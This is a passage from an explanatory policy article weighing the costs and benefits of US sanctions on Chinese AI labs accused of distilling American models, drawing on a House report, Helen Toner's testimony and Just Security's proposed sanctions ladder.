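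### What it would cost to cut off the Chinese labs

Sanctions on Chinese labs would also hurt American companies that use their models. In a report of 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees found no competitive American open-weight alternative. They also described how widely American companies use the Chinese models, with examples that include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Businesses choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

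The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off access, according to Chen and Li. The administration is also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The rule would not require xAI to disclose its use of OpenAI's models.

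Just Security expected the first phase of its ladder to cause little disruption in the United States. That may still be right, because American companies can keep running models they have already downloaded. Full blocking sanctions would hurt American businesses more, especially those that buy access directly from Moonshot or Alibaba or rely on them for updates. The number of such businesses will grow the longer the government waits.

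Toner warned senators more broadly that measures aimed only at distillation "could easily end up being harmful on net". Such measures might restrict how American companies sell their products, or take staff away from more important work, such as detecting Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. She preferred measures that help against several threats at once, including sharing intelligence and improving the labs' security.

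Supporters of sanctions reply that better defences don't change a Chinese lab's incentives. Just Security calls private defences "triage", because a lab that loses its accounts can open new ones and faces no serious penalty for trying. Z.AI's delay is some evidence against this, since defences that make distillation slow and unreliable also make it less worthwhile. But OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep paying for these defences, which also inconvenience their honest customers.

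Toner and Just Security disagree less than they appear to. Toner worries mostly about burdens on American AI companies, whereas sanctions would fall on Chinese labs and their customers. She also wants the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether the labs coordinate their distillation and whether the Chinese government helps them. Just Security says each phase depends on the government's ability to build an evidentiary record, which would require the same information. The September advisory is not good enough for that record, because it claims DeepSeek trained R1 on models that didn't exist at the time.
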